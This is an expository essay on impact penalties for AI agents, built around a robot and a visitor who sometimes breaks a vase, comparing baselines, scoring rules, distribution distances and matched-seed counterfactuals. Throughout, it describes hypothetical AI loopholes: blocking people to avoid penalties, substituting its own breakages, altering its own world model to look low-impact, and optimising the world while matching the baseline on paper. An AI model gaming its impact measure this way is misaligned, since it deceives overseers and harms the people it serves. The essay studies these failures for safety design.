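| 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.180 |
| 30% | 0.130 | 0.441 | 0.340 |

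A designer who compares simulators by absolute error will therefore choose one in which the vase never breaks.

Proper rules can also rank imperfect forecasts differently. The Brier score ranks a forecast of 0.1% above one of 25%, while the logarithmic score ranks 25% higher because it heavily penalises leaving out things that happen. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that these differences persist even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule must depend on what the forecasts are for. For a baseline that must not leave out accidents, the logarithmic score seems the better choice.

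Both rules also reward sharpness. In the mixed population, predicting 10% for everyone gives an average Brier score of 0.09, while predicting each person's behaviour correctly gives zero. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) states more generally that, among forecasts that are calibrated at every value they take, the sharpest has the lowest expected score.

A visitor's path needs a rule for positions. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of a forecast, when the outcome is y, is

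E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. Take the visitor who passes the table a metre to the left or a metre to the right, equally often. Whether the simulator predicts both paths equally often, only the left one or the average path through the table, the first term averages one metre. The second term separates them. It is zero for either single path and half a metre for the two-path forecast, whose score is therefore 0.5 against 1 for the others.

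The energy score extends this to whole trajectories by putting the positions at all time steps into one list and measuring the distance between lists. Suppose the visitor passes two tables and always stays on the same side. A simulator that picks the side at random again at the second table gets a CRPS of 0.5 at each table, the same as a correct simulator. The energy score for both tables is 0.71 for the correct simulator and 0.85 for the one that picks again. The designer can estimate the energy score by averaging the distances between a few rollouts and one recording, then subtracting half the average distance between pairs of rollouts.

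### Calibrated at each step, wrong over the evening

If every step's probability were correct given everything that had happened so far, multiplying the probabilities would give the correct probability for the evening. Calibration is a weaker condition, because it only requires the forecasts to be right on average.

Suppose the visitor walks past the vase 30 times in an evening, and the simulator gives a 1% chance of a bump each time. This forecast is calibrated if one pass in a hundred ends in a bump. Even then, the share of evenings with a bump could be anywhere from 1%, if the bumps come 30 at a time on the same few evenings, to 30%, if no evening has more than one. A simulator that treats the passes as independent predicts 26%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes the same point about AI agents, whose errors at different steps are correlated because each step builds on the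 agent's earlier output.

The joint forecast matters even if a designer only wants to predict the next visit. Wen and colleagues prove that a predictor that updates after each observation, without revisiting old data, must retain much of the information in the joint distribution to predict well. For example, it must retain information about whether one accident makes another by the same guest more likely.

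Simulators of real people can be overconfident. In *A Monte Carlo Framework for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Sequence Prediction*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used likelihood training on recordings of people playing five Atari video games. Each network learned to predict a player's next action from a screenshot and the actions so far. The researchers then sampled whole sequences and compared the predicted frequency of each action at each later step with how often players took it. The networks were overconfident, with an average gap of between 4 and 9 percentage points, depending on the game. A training change that varied with the position in the sequence reduced the gap to between 1.5 and 5 points.

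The gap was largest near the start of the sequences, which is surprising if one expects errors to build up over time. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, agents were too confident of their own success late in a task, and averaging over all steps hid this. The designer should therefore check calibration separately for different parts of the evening.

A check can also reject a good simulator by mistake. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts a 90% range for each of two independent quantities. Both quantities fall inside their ranges only 81% of the time. With ten independent quantities, all ten fall inside their ranges only 35% of the time.

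### What a wrong frequency does to the penalty

Suppose the penalty is |q − f|, where q is the real frequency of breakage when the robot acts and f is the frequency the simulator predicts if the robot does nothing. The true baseline is still 10%.

| What the robot does | q | Penalty if f = 2% | Penalty if f = 10% | Penalty if f = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Blocks the visitor every evening | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
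| Blocks the visitor on 80% of evenings | 0.02 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Lets the visitor in and breaks 20 more vases per hundred evenings | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0 |

When the simulator predicts 2%, a robot that does nothing incurs a penalty of 0.08, which it can avoid by keeping the visitor out on four evenings in five. When the simulator predicts 30%, the robot does best by breaking vases until the total reaches 30%. With a penalty weight β of 10, the robot would give up to 0.8 points of task reward per evening to prevent accidents in the first case, and up to 2 points to cause them in the second.

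The low forecast is probably the likelier error with language models, which tend to simulate too little variety.

The designer can avoid penalising the robot for doing nothing by using the simulator for both sides of the comparison. The penalty for doing nothing is then |f − f| = 0, however wrong the forecast f is. But other actions still get the wrong penalty. Blocking the visitor should get a penalty of 0.1, but it gets 0.02 with the low forecast and 0.3 with the high one. The simulator also has to predict what people do once the robot acts, and that prediction can be wrong too. For example, the vase may still be at risk if the visitor finds the doorway blocked and comes in through the kitchen.

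### The evening that nobody can observe

These checks all need evenings on which the robot did nothing. Once it acts, the designer can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) uses the standard notation for this problem. Y(1) is the outcome if the robot acts, and Y(0) is the outcome if it stays idle. Both are defined for each evening, but the designer sees only one of them because the robot either acts or stays idle that evening.

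People also change in response to what a robot does. Suppose a robot has spent a year steadying wobbling vases, and the guests have stopped looking where they are going. The stepwise inaction baseline, in which the robot is idle only from tonight, gives a 15% chance that they break the vase. The baseline of inaction from the start, in which it was idle all year, still gives 10%. We can't check the 15% figure against records from before the robot arrived, because the guests had not yet become careless.

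Back-testing is the easiest partial remedy. Before the robot arrives, the designer trains the simulator on records up to, for example, June, has it predict July to September, and scores the predictions against the records for those months. A good score shows that the simulator can predict a few months ahead how people who have never lived with the robot will behave, but back-testing can't detect the rise to 15%.

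A designer can test a forecast of how often guests break things without the robot's involvement by leaving the robot idle on a random one in ten evenings. The designer then compares the frequency of breakage on those evenings with the forecast. The evenings must be chosen at random because a robot that was idle only on quiet evenings would make the guests look more careful than they are. The robot also must not know the schedule in advance, or it could prepare for its idle evenings. This method estimates the stepwise baseline for people as they are now. A single household would need about 25 years to collect 900 idle evenings. Three hundred households could do it in a month, but the result would be an average over all of them. Where the AI prevents something worse than a broken vase, each idle evening risks letting that harm happen.

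To estimate the baseline of inaction from the start, the designer needs a randomly chosen, held-out group of households that never get a robot. Their guests remain careful, so the vase keeps breaking on 10% of evenings. The comparison assumes that one household's results don't depend on whether another has a robot. This assumption fails if guests become careless in homes with robots and stay careless when they visit homes without them. It becomes harder to satisfy as robots spread, because eventually even the held-out households are in a town where most homes have one.

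The designer can use randomly withheld evenings and held-out groups to detect and correct a forecast that is wrong on average. But these checks can't recover the missing outcome of a particular evening, so they can't detect a robot that replaces the visitor's breakages with its own.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction seems to avoid this problem, because its guarantee holds however poor the simulator is. Suppose the simulator predicts how close the visitor will come to the table. The designer measures the simulator's errors on 99 recorded evenings that were not in its training data. If the 90th smallest error is 40 centimetres, the designer predicts that tonight's distance will be within 40 centimetres of the forecast. Over repeated use, ranges built this way contain the outcome at least 90% of the time.

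The guarantee requires the new evening to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. An evening after a year with the robot is not exchangeable with evenings from before the robot arrived. A designer could recalibrate on randomly withheld evenings, but would have to keep doing so as the guests changed.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over evenings. For the vase, the prediction "whole" is correct on 90% of evenings, so it meets a 90% guarantee even though it misses every accident. If one guest in ten always breaks the vase, the prediction is wrong every time that guest comes. The method also produces a set of outcomes without their probabilities, so it can't supply the probability needed to compute the penalty |q − f|.

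Longer rollouts are also harder to check. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) notes that separate guarantees for each stage don't generally imply a guarantee for the whole sequence. To fix this, it calibrates each stage only on the cases that met all the earlier conditions, which leaves less data for later stages.

### Tests under interventions

A simulator that predicts people well in ordinary conditions may still fail when something new happens to them. A randomised experiment is a good way to test this because it records how people behaved both with and without an intervention.

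*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) uses data from an experiment that assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to a control group or to one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change. Three small language models simulated each participant's beliefs, support for climate policies and willingness to do a task that would get trees planted. Li and Ji measured how far the simulated answers were from the real ones, and how far the simulated effects of the messages and exercises were from the real effects.

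The language models predicted the answers almost as well as two statistical models fitted to human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 percentage points against 23 to 24. Their errors in predicting the effects were about twice as large as those of the statistical models, at around 9 points against 4.4. Across countries, errors on the answers were almost unrelated to errors on the effects, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

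The prompt that best reproduced the control group's answers showed the model answers from similar people. It increased the error on predicted effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about tree planting, the error rose from 8 to 44 points. This is a problem for back-testing, which also selects simulators by how well they predict people whom nothing has yet affected.

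Li and Ji found that part of the explanation was that GPT-4o mini linked action too closely to belief. Beliefs about climate change had a correlation of 0.39 with tree planting in its simulations, but only 0.11 in the human data. The model seems to have predicted people's actions from their beliefs.

The study provides little evidence about simulators designed to produce a spread, because its main measure of realism was absolute error, which isn't a proper score for a distribution, and the models ran at temperature zero. The models were also small and are now old.

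Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments in which participants learned how many others support climate action. On three of four measures of people's intentions, the simulated effect was within the chosen margin of 0.10 standard deviations from the real one. But the real effects were so small that a fixed prediction of "no effect" would have passed on all four. In one of the experiments, the message changed people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, while the simulated change was 0.065.

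The same problem would arise with the vase. If the robot's humming reduces accidents from 10% to 9% and the designer accepts errors of up to two percentage points, a simulator that leaves out the humming would still pass. Shao and colleagues recommend working out beforehand whether a prediction of no change would pass.

By that standard, language models have some ability to predict effects. Shao and colleagues reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments, and 58 came within 0.20 standard deviations of the human result. A prediction of no effect would also have come that close in 42 of these, but not in the other 16. A model with GPT-4's level of noise but no response to the interventions would have produced fewer than two close predictions where a prediction of no effect failed.

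Neither study guarantees that the interventions were new to the models. Li and Ji used published experiments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of its two experiments in all 20 attempts, although it never reproduced the published figure that the message contained. A stricter test would record the simulator's predictions before anyone runs the experiment. For a household robot, the designer could record a forecast for the idle evenings before the lottery picks them.

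## Comparing one distribution of outcomes with another

The penalty |q − f| covers only how often one vase breaks, but a robot can change much more about a room. Several proposals therefore compare the whole distribution of outcomes with the AI to the distribution without it. The designer doesn't have to pick a single predicted evening. If the robot changes nothing, the two distributions are identical and the penalty is zero.

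### Billions of features

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed an early version. Their baseline is the distribution over worlds in which the signal to turn on the AI got lost. They can't compare these worlds atom by atom, because a world with a running AI never exactly matches one without it. Instead, they describe each world by the values of a long list of variables and treat worlds with the same values as equivalent, which they call coarse graining. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For a very capable AI they would want millions or billions of such variables. The penalty is

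R = maxᵥ |P(v | AI on) − P(v | AI off)|

where v is one complete set of values. With a single variable for whether the vase is broken, R is |q − 0.1|.

This can work even if nobody cares about Io. The hope is that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI already in control of the world could set them all to whatever values it wanted, so the penalty has to keep it from gaining that control.

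The baseline distribution also has to include what people would keep doing without the AI. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* does this with a "no-agent transition matrix", which gives the probability of each next state if nobody deploys the AI. In its example, a person has been building a city in Minecraft, and the city tends to keep improving without the AI.

Choosing the variables is difficult. They can include a whole county's electricity consumption, but not the AI's own, which directly shows whether the AI is on. The physical size of an effect is also a poor guide to its importance. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would displace far less mass. Instead of using physical size, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a distance between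 distributions of states that is closely tied to attainable utility preservation.

When there are many variables, the maximum difference can also be tiny even if the robot has a large effect. Suppose a hundred rooms each have a vase and a visitor, and each vase independently has a 0.1 chance of breaking. The most likely combination, with every vase whole, has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If a robot raises each vase's chance of breaking to 0.5, about forty more vases break, but no combination's probability changes by more than 1 in 38,000. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum. Half the sum of the absolute differences would be close to 1 here, but a designer could not estimate it from a thousand rollouts, because hardly any two would show the same combination. Comparing the vases one at a time gives a difference of 0.4 for each and takes far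 fewer rollouts, but it can't detect a change in how often particular vases break together.

### Why unpredictable effects drop out

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he gets apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast has a large effect, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't want the penalty to count it, since many small things could have changed the result.

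Comparing probabilities leaves out effects the AI can't predict, just as comparing expected values does. If the AI predicts that Alice has a 50% chance of winning after either breakfast, the difference between the two probabilities is zero.

If the AI knows that apricots will make the voter choose Alice, serving them may raise her chance from 50% to nearly 100%, and the penalty becomes about 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein see this as an advantage because it helps distinguish deliberate effects from accidental ones. But this works only if whoever computes the probabilities knows at least as much as the AI. If the AI computes its own penalty, it has an incentive, which Naiff and Goel discuss, to alter its model of the world until its actions appear to have little impact. They found little research on how to prevent this.

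### How SafeLife compares distributions

Researchers have run a measure of this kind in SafeLife, the game of growing and dying cells. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, use the whole distribution of inaction outcomes as the baseline because the game can be random or chaotic. If the agent's episode lasts t steps, they run a copy of the starting board for t steps without the agent and then record the next 1,000 states. They also record 1,000 states after the agent's episode ends. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, explain that averaging over later states is meant to let the board settle.

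For each square and each type of cell, the measure computes a density, which is the share of the 1,000 states in which that square holds that type. It then compares the densities with and without the agent using the earth-mover (or Wasserstein) distance, which is the average distance that one distribution has to move to match the other.

In SafeLife, the penalty for moving a cell by d squares is tanh(d/5), which rises from 0 towards 1 as d grows. The penalty is about 0.2 for a move of one square, 0.76 for a move of five, and 1 for creating or destroying a cell. A pattern that shifts slightly is therefore penalised much less than one that disappears.

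With 1,000 states, the noise floor is roughly 10% of the average number of stochastic cells. It falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of states, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 states.

The measure did expose a bad penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents to remove unwanted patterns on boards with spawners, which create yellow cells at random. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.09 for disturbance to yellow cells, about the noise floor. An agent with a moderate penalty for departures from the starting state scored 0.91, because it destroyed new patterns to restore that state. It completed almost as much of its task as the agent with no penalty (70% against 76%). When the task was to create patterns instead, the same penalty left the yellow score at 0.09.

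These results show that the measure can detect interference, but not how an agent would behave if it had to minimise the measure, because Wainwright and Eckersley use it only for testing. They argue that training on it would only fit agents to the test.

The measure also discards part of the distribution by averaging each square separately. Suppose a visitor would break one of ten vases, chosen at random, and the robot replaces this with a 10% chance that all ten break. Each vase has a 10% chance of breaking in both cases, so the measure can miss the change, as can a penalty on the expected number of whole vases. Comparing the distributions of the number of broken vases would reveal it.

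### One long run or many short ones

Recording 1,000 successive states from a single run can replace 1,000 separate runs if the environment is ergodic, meaning that each kind of state takes up the same share of one long run as it does of a large collection of separate runs. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that SafeLife is close enough to ergodic because its patterns either settle into still or oscillating shapes or keep regrowing over periods much shorter than 1,000 steps, and because the small board limits rare structures that would otherwise keep spreading. For a 1,000-step episode, the single-run method takes 2,000 steps of simulation, while 1,000 separate runs would take a million.

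It fails for the vase because nothing moves after the visitor has gone home. If the simulation continues past that point, the 1,000 states either all show the vase whole or all show it broken, so they amount to one random draw. Even if the robot does nothing, two such samples differ by 0.18 on average, however many states the designer records.

Extending the run by another 1,000 evenings makes the baseline worse. If nobody replaces the vase, the visitor breaks it after about ten evenings and it stays broken. The vase is then broken in about 99% of the sampled states, so a robot that smashes it on the first evening receives a penalty of only about 0.01.

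If the host replaced the vase every morning, the shortcut would work for a visitor whose accidents are independent, because 1,000 evenings would include about 100 accidents. It would still fail if one visitor in ten always breaks the vase and the rest never do, because a single run follows one visitor and gives a rate of either 0% or 100%.

Much of what people do is irreversible in this sense, and people also learn and change their habits. A simulator of people therefore has to start many separate rollouts from the same situation. Even in SafeLife, the shortcut benefits from the fences around the spawners in the test levels. An unfenced spawner could destroy a fragile pattern in some runs and leave it intact in others, and sampling more later states from one run would not show how often each happens.

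### Four measures on the vase

With separate rollouts, the designer still has to choose how to compare the two distributions. Let X be 1 if the vase breaks when the robot acts and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the same for the baseline. The obvious choice is the expected distance between independent draws, E|X − Y|. Naiff and Goel apply a measure of this form to lists of features, as their example of how to implement Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal. For the vase, the expected distance is 0.1 + 0.8q, the same as the penalty against a random draw, so it also rewards the robot for keeping the visitor out.

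The trouble is that the expected distance includes the variation within each distribution as well as the difference between them. Energy distance subtracts that variation. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, define it as

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

where X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws from the same two distributions. Two evenings with the robot differ with probability 2q(1 − q), and two evenings without it differ with probability 0.18. The energy distance is therefore

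2(0.1 + 0.8q) − 2q(1 − q) − 0.18 = 2(q − 0.1)²

This is zero if the robot does nothing and positive for any change in the frequency, so it removes the interference incentive. Earth-mover distance also removes it. That distance is |q − 0.1|, because turning one distribution into the other means moving that much probability between "whole" and "broken", which are a distance of 1 apart.

| What the robot does | q | Expected distance | Energy distance | Earth-mover distance | KL divergence from the baseline |
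|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks the visitor | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| Blocks the visitor and breaks the vase itself on 10% of evenings | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the vase every evening | 1 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.9 | 2.30 |

The last three measures treat rare events differently. Suppose a room could not catch fire without the robot, and the robot creates a one-in-a-million risk of fire. The KL divergence is then infinite. The earth-mover distance is a millionth of the distance between an intact room and a burnt one, and the energy distance is even smaller because it squares the change in probability.

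This squaring can make the penalty for risking a rare disaster too small. Suppose no vase would break without the robot, and the outcome is measured by the number of broken vases. Breaking one vase for certain and taking a 1% risk of breaking a hundred both have an earth-mover distance of 1, but the energy distance is 2 for the certain breakage and only 0.02 for the gamble. Squaring also favours many small effects over one large one. If ten robots each raise the breakage rate by one percentage point, their penalties total 0.002, while a single robot that raises it by ten points gets a penalty of 0.02. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact.

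KL divergence has the opposite fault. Bellemare and colleagues note that it ignores how close two outcomes are. If the robot moves a vase one centimetre, to a spot where it would never otherwise have stood, the divergence is infinite, as it would be for the fire. Armstrong and Levinstein reject KL divergence because any fact that reveals whether the AI is on makes it infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2, as Miret and colleagues point out, but it would also give the one-centimetre move and the fire the same value if neither outcome overlapped with the baseline.

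Earth-mover distance seems the best of the four for damage that adds up, since it penalises a change in proportion to both its probability and its size. But it has a weakness when the designer has only a few rollouts.

### How many rollouts the comparison needs

Suppose the designer knows q exactly but estimates the baseline from five fresh rollouts each time. In 59% of cases, none of the five rollouts includes a broken vase. Averaged over all such estimates, the earth-mover distance is 0.118 for a robot that does nothing and 0.1 for one that blocks the visitor, so the incentive to interfere returns. With six rollouts or fewer, the robot does best by blocking the visitor every evening.

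This is an instance of a theorem by Bellemare and colleagues that minimising earth-mover distance to a sample can lead to the wrong distribution, and sometimes to one with no randomness. Energy distance does not have this problem. With it, estimating the baseline from m rollouts adds 0.18/m to the average penalty of every action, so the order of the actions does not change.

When the designer estimates both distributions from the same number of rollouts, the average earth-mover distance for doing nothing is 0.10 with ten rollouts each, 0.034 with a hundred and 0.011 with a thousand. With ten, the penalty for doing nothing is as large as the penalty for blocking the visitor.

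A designer can measure this noise floor by comparing sets of rollouts from the same simulator. In *A generalized residual technique for analyzing complex movement models*, Potts, Auger-Méthé and colleagues (2014) use a similar procedure to test models of animal movement. They simulate many paths from a model and measure how far each lies from the model's own predictions. They reject the model if the real animals' distance falls outside the middle 95% of those results. An impact penalty could likewise ignore any distance that often arises by chance between two sets of rollouts with an idle robot.

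*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) uses energy distance in this way on AI agents. A language model labelled passages in an agent's earlier reasoning as wasteful, and the researchers sampled 16 next actions with those passages and 16 without them. They then used a permutation test, which repeatedly splits the 32 actions into two random groups to find how often chance alone gives as large a distance. On one benchmark, removing the passages produced a significant shift in 10.5% of turns, compared with 37.9% for removing all the earlier reasoning. With their 5% significance threshold, about one turn in twenty would show a significant shift even if the removal had no effect.

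Sixteen rollouts are too few to reliably detect the robot's interference in the vase example. If the robot always blocks the visitor, the same test detects a change only if at least five of the 16 idle evenings end with a broken vase, which happens less than 2% of the time. With 100 rollouts on each side, it detects the blocking about 94% of the time. Tolerating noise therefore also lets some interference go undetected, and more goes undetected when the designer runs fewer simulations.

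### The same frequency on different evenings

More rollouts don't help against substitution. If a robot keeps the visitor out and breaks the vase itself on 10% of evenings, the distribution stays exactly the same. Any measure that depends only on the two distributions and is zero when they match therefore gives the robot no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein concede a more alarming version of this, in which an AI produces a distribution that looks like the baseline on paper, while in practice the world is optimised for the AI's goal.

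*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example. Half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so a penalty based on survival rates would be the same for both. But the second treatment kills 10% of patients who would have lived without it, as a share of everyone treated. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour the first.

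*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows how precisely the two distributions determine the share of evenings that the robot makes worse. If each leaves the vase broken on 10% of evenings, the share on which the robot breaks a vase that would have survived can be anything from zero to 10%. It is zero if the robot breaks the vase only on evenings when the visitor would have done so, and 10% if it breaks the vase only on other evenings. For the robot that chooses its evenings at random, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%.

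Someone who cares only about the number of vases could reasonably reply that nothing has been lost if all the vases belong to one host who doesn't mind who breaks them. That reply is much harder to defend when a robot company serves a hundred hosts, since some of them lose vases that their own guests would have left alone. The visitors also lose the freedom to come in.

The objection is less damaging than the interference incentive, though. When the baseline is a single prediction, the robot can lower its penalty by keeping the visitor out. Here, substitution incurs exactly the same penalty as doing nothing, so the robot has a reason to do it only if it gains something else, such as time saved by pushing past the vase.

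### Adding finer features

The simplest reply is to describe the evening in more detail. If a variable records whether the visitor enters the room, blocking the doorway changes the probability of entry from 1 to 0, and the robot that substitutes its own breakages is penalised. But the robot could let the visitor in, catch the vase whenever it wobbles and break it on other evenings instead. The probability of entry would then stay at 1, so the new variable would add no penalty.

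A variable for "broken by the robot" would catch this too. But its probability is always zero when the AI is off, and Armstrong and Levinstein exclude such variables. Everything useful the robot does is also "done by the robot", so the designer would again have to list which of its acts count as damage.

Extra detail also adds noise to the comparison. If the variables included everyone's exact position, hardly any two rollouts would match, and the designer would need far more rollouts to show that an idle robot had changed nothing.

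### Comparing within subgroups

The designer can instead keep the same outcome but compare distributions within groups of similar evenings. Suppose the visitor drinks wine on one evening in five, breaks the vase on half of those evenings and never breaks it otherwise. If the robot keeps the visitor out and breaks the vase on a random 10% of all evenings, the overall rate doesn't change, but the rate falls from 50% to 10% on evenings with wine and rises from zero to 10% on the others. The weighted average of the earth-mover distances within the two groups is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16, so the robot is penalised.

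Dividing the evenings into subgroups also narrows Kallus's bounds. The visitor would never have broken the vase on sober evenings, so the robot caused every breakage on those evenings. The share of all evenings made worse must therefore lie between 8% and 10%, whereas without the subgroups it could have been zero.

Kallus proves that subgroups answer the question completely only if, in every subgroup where the robot acts differently from the baseline, the outcome is certain either with the robot or without it. Evenings with wine don't meet this condition. A robot that knows about the wine can keep the visitor out on those evenings and break the vase itself on half of them, so the distance within both groups is zero.

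Dividing the evenings into more subgroups would help only while each subgroup still had enough rollouts. A thousand rollouts spread over a hundred subgroups leave ten in each, which returns the noise floor to 0.10.

### Recording who caused what

Richens and colleagues conclude that a measure of harm needs a causal model. In their model, each variable is a fixed function of its causes and a noise term, so the designer can ask what would have happened on the same evening if the robot had taken a default action, such as doing nothing. The harm of an action is the expected loss of value compared with the default, counting only the cases where the default would have been better. If a whole vase is worth 1, the robot that breaks vases at random causes a harm of 0.09 per evening. It also brings a benefit of 0.09 by saving vases from the visitor, so comparing averages shows no change.

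This measure detects the substitution, but a penalty on harm alone would still let the robot block the visitor, since that breaks nothing. The measure also needs much more information. Richens and colleagues stress that outcome statistics can't show what would have happened in a particular case, so the designer has to know how actions and chance combine to produce the outcome.

A log of who knocked the vase over would be easier to keep, but also easier to get around. A robot could move the vase to the edge of the table and let the visitor brush against it, and the log would record that the visitor knocked it over.

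Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to judging harm case by case at all. In their invented example, patients with latent tuberculosis can get no treatment, weak antibiotics or strong antibiotics, and the possible outcomes are ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects). At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics, so the comparisons form a circle. The average rank is 3.5 for all three options. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare the expected value of each option, which can't produce a circle.

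An impact penalty can avoid the circle by comparing every option with the same inaction baseline, which gives each option a single number. The stepwise inaction baseline is more vulnerable to the circle because it restarts from the robot's latest choice. A robot could switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, each switch helping at least half the patients, and still leave most of them worse off than if it had done nothing.

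Their other objection is harder to answer. Even a randomised trial never shows the same patient's outcomes both with and without treatment, so we can't tell from it how many patients the treatment harmed. A simulator can run the same evening with and without the robot, using the same chance events, but no recording of a real evening could confirm that the two outcomes were paired correctly.

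## Comparing matched rollouts that share the same chance events

In a computer simulation, chance events such as a visitor's stumble depend on a random-number generator. If the designer starts the generator from the same number, called the seed, it produces the same random numbers again. She can therefore simulate one evening twice, once with the robot's action and once with the robot idle, and compare what happens to the vase. A visitor who was going to stumble that evening stumbles in both rollouts, unless the robot prevents it.

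Krakovna and colleagues suggested this in 2020, in the same appendix as their vase example. They want to compare the agent's effects with one specific counterfactual, in which the person either has the accident or doesn't, rather than with an average over everything that could have happened.

### One evening, simulated twice

With the same damage rule as before, a robot that does nothing always gets a penalty of zero, because its two rollouts are identical. If it blocks the visitor, the vases differ only on the 10% of evenings when the visitor would have had an accident, so the expected penalty is 0.1. If it blocks the visitor and breaks the vase itself on a random 10% of evenings, it may break a vase that the visitor would have left whole (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09) or spare one that the visitor would have broken (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), so the expected penalty is 0.18.

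| What the robot does | Independent random draw | Difference between frequencies | Matched rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks the visitor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Blocks the visitor and breaks the vase itself on 10% of evenings | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

Comparing frequencies hides the substitution because the vases lost on some evenings cancel the vases saved on others. With matched rollouts, we take the absolute difference for each evening and then average, so losses and savings don't cancel. The matched penalty is therefore never smaller than the difference between the frequencies.

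Matching also takes fewer simulations. With two independent sets of a hundred rollouts, the average earth mover's distance for doing nothing was 0.034, whereas a single matched pair gives exactly zero. With a hundred matched pairs, the estimated penalty for blocking is 0.1, with a standard error of 0.03.

Krakovna and her co-authors use the seed to refine their definition of an interference incentive, which now exists if the baseline policy is not optimal from the initial state once the seed is fixed. Their proof that a reference agent removes the incentive covers only deterministic environments, but fixing the seed makes a random environment deterministic, so the proof should apply to each seed separately.

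In the flower-arranging task, the robot earns 0.81 for doing nothing and 0.9 for blocking the visitor when the evenings are independent. With a shared seed, it earns 0.9 either way, because the two vases break on the same evenings if it does nothing, and the reference vase still breaks on 10% of evenings if it blocks the visitor.

Krakovna and colleagues doubt that anyone could match rollouts this way outside simulated environments, since nobody can rerun events in a real living room with the same random seed. A designer can get round this by running both rollouts in a simulator before the robot acts and basing the penalty on its predictions. Alternatively, she can wait until the evening is over and infer from what happened how lucky the visitor was.

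### Inferring the luck behind a real evening

A structural causal model gives "the same luck" an exact meaning. It writes each variable as a fixed function of its direct causes and a noise term:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ, and the noise term Uᵢ stands for everything else that affects it. All the chance is in the noise terms, so their values determine the rest of the evening. An action changes the causes but not the noise terms.

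*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes how to use a structural causal model to estimate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The method, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is to infer the noise from what happened, change the action, and rerun the model with that noise.

Suppose the robot moves the table closer to the visitor's path, which raises the risk of the vase breaking from 10% to 30%. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1. In the model, the vase breaks if U is below 0.3, and with the table in its old place the vase would break only if U were below 0.1.

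If the vase breaks, the designer infers that U was somewhere below 0.3, with every value equally likely. She puts the table back in the model and replays the evening. The vase breaks in one case out of three, so there is a two-thirds chance that it broke because the robot moved the table. If the vase survives, U was at least 0.3, and it would also have survived with the table in its old place. Overall, the vase breaks in 0.3 × 1/3 = 10% of replays, which is the correct baseline. Oberst and Sontag prove that this method always gives the correct averages.

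If the robot keeps the visitor out, the vase survives whatever the value of U, so its survival gives no information about U. The replay can then give only the original 10%, and the designer never learns on which evenings the robot prevented an accident.

Oberst and Sontag used the method to check a treatment policy for simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An algorithm had learned the policy from 1,000 patient records that left out glucose levels and diabetes. Two standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the one that had produced the records, although it was worse. Replaying the records under the new policy gave an equally optimistic estimate. But the replays also identified the 10% of patients who had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy stopped treatment while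 the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and all five replays ended with the patient going home.

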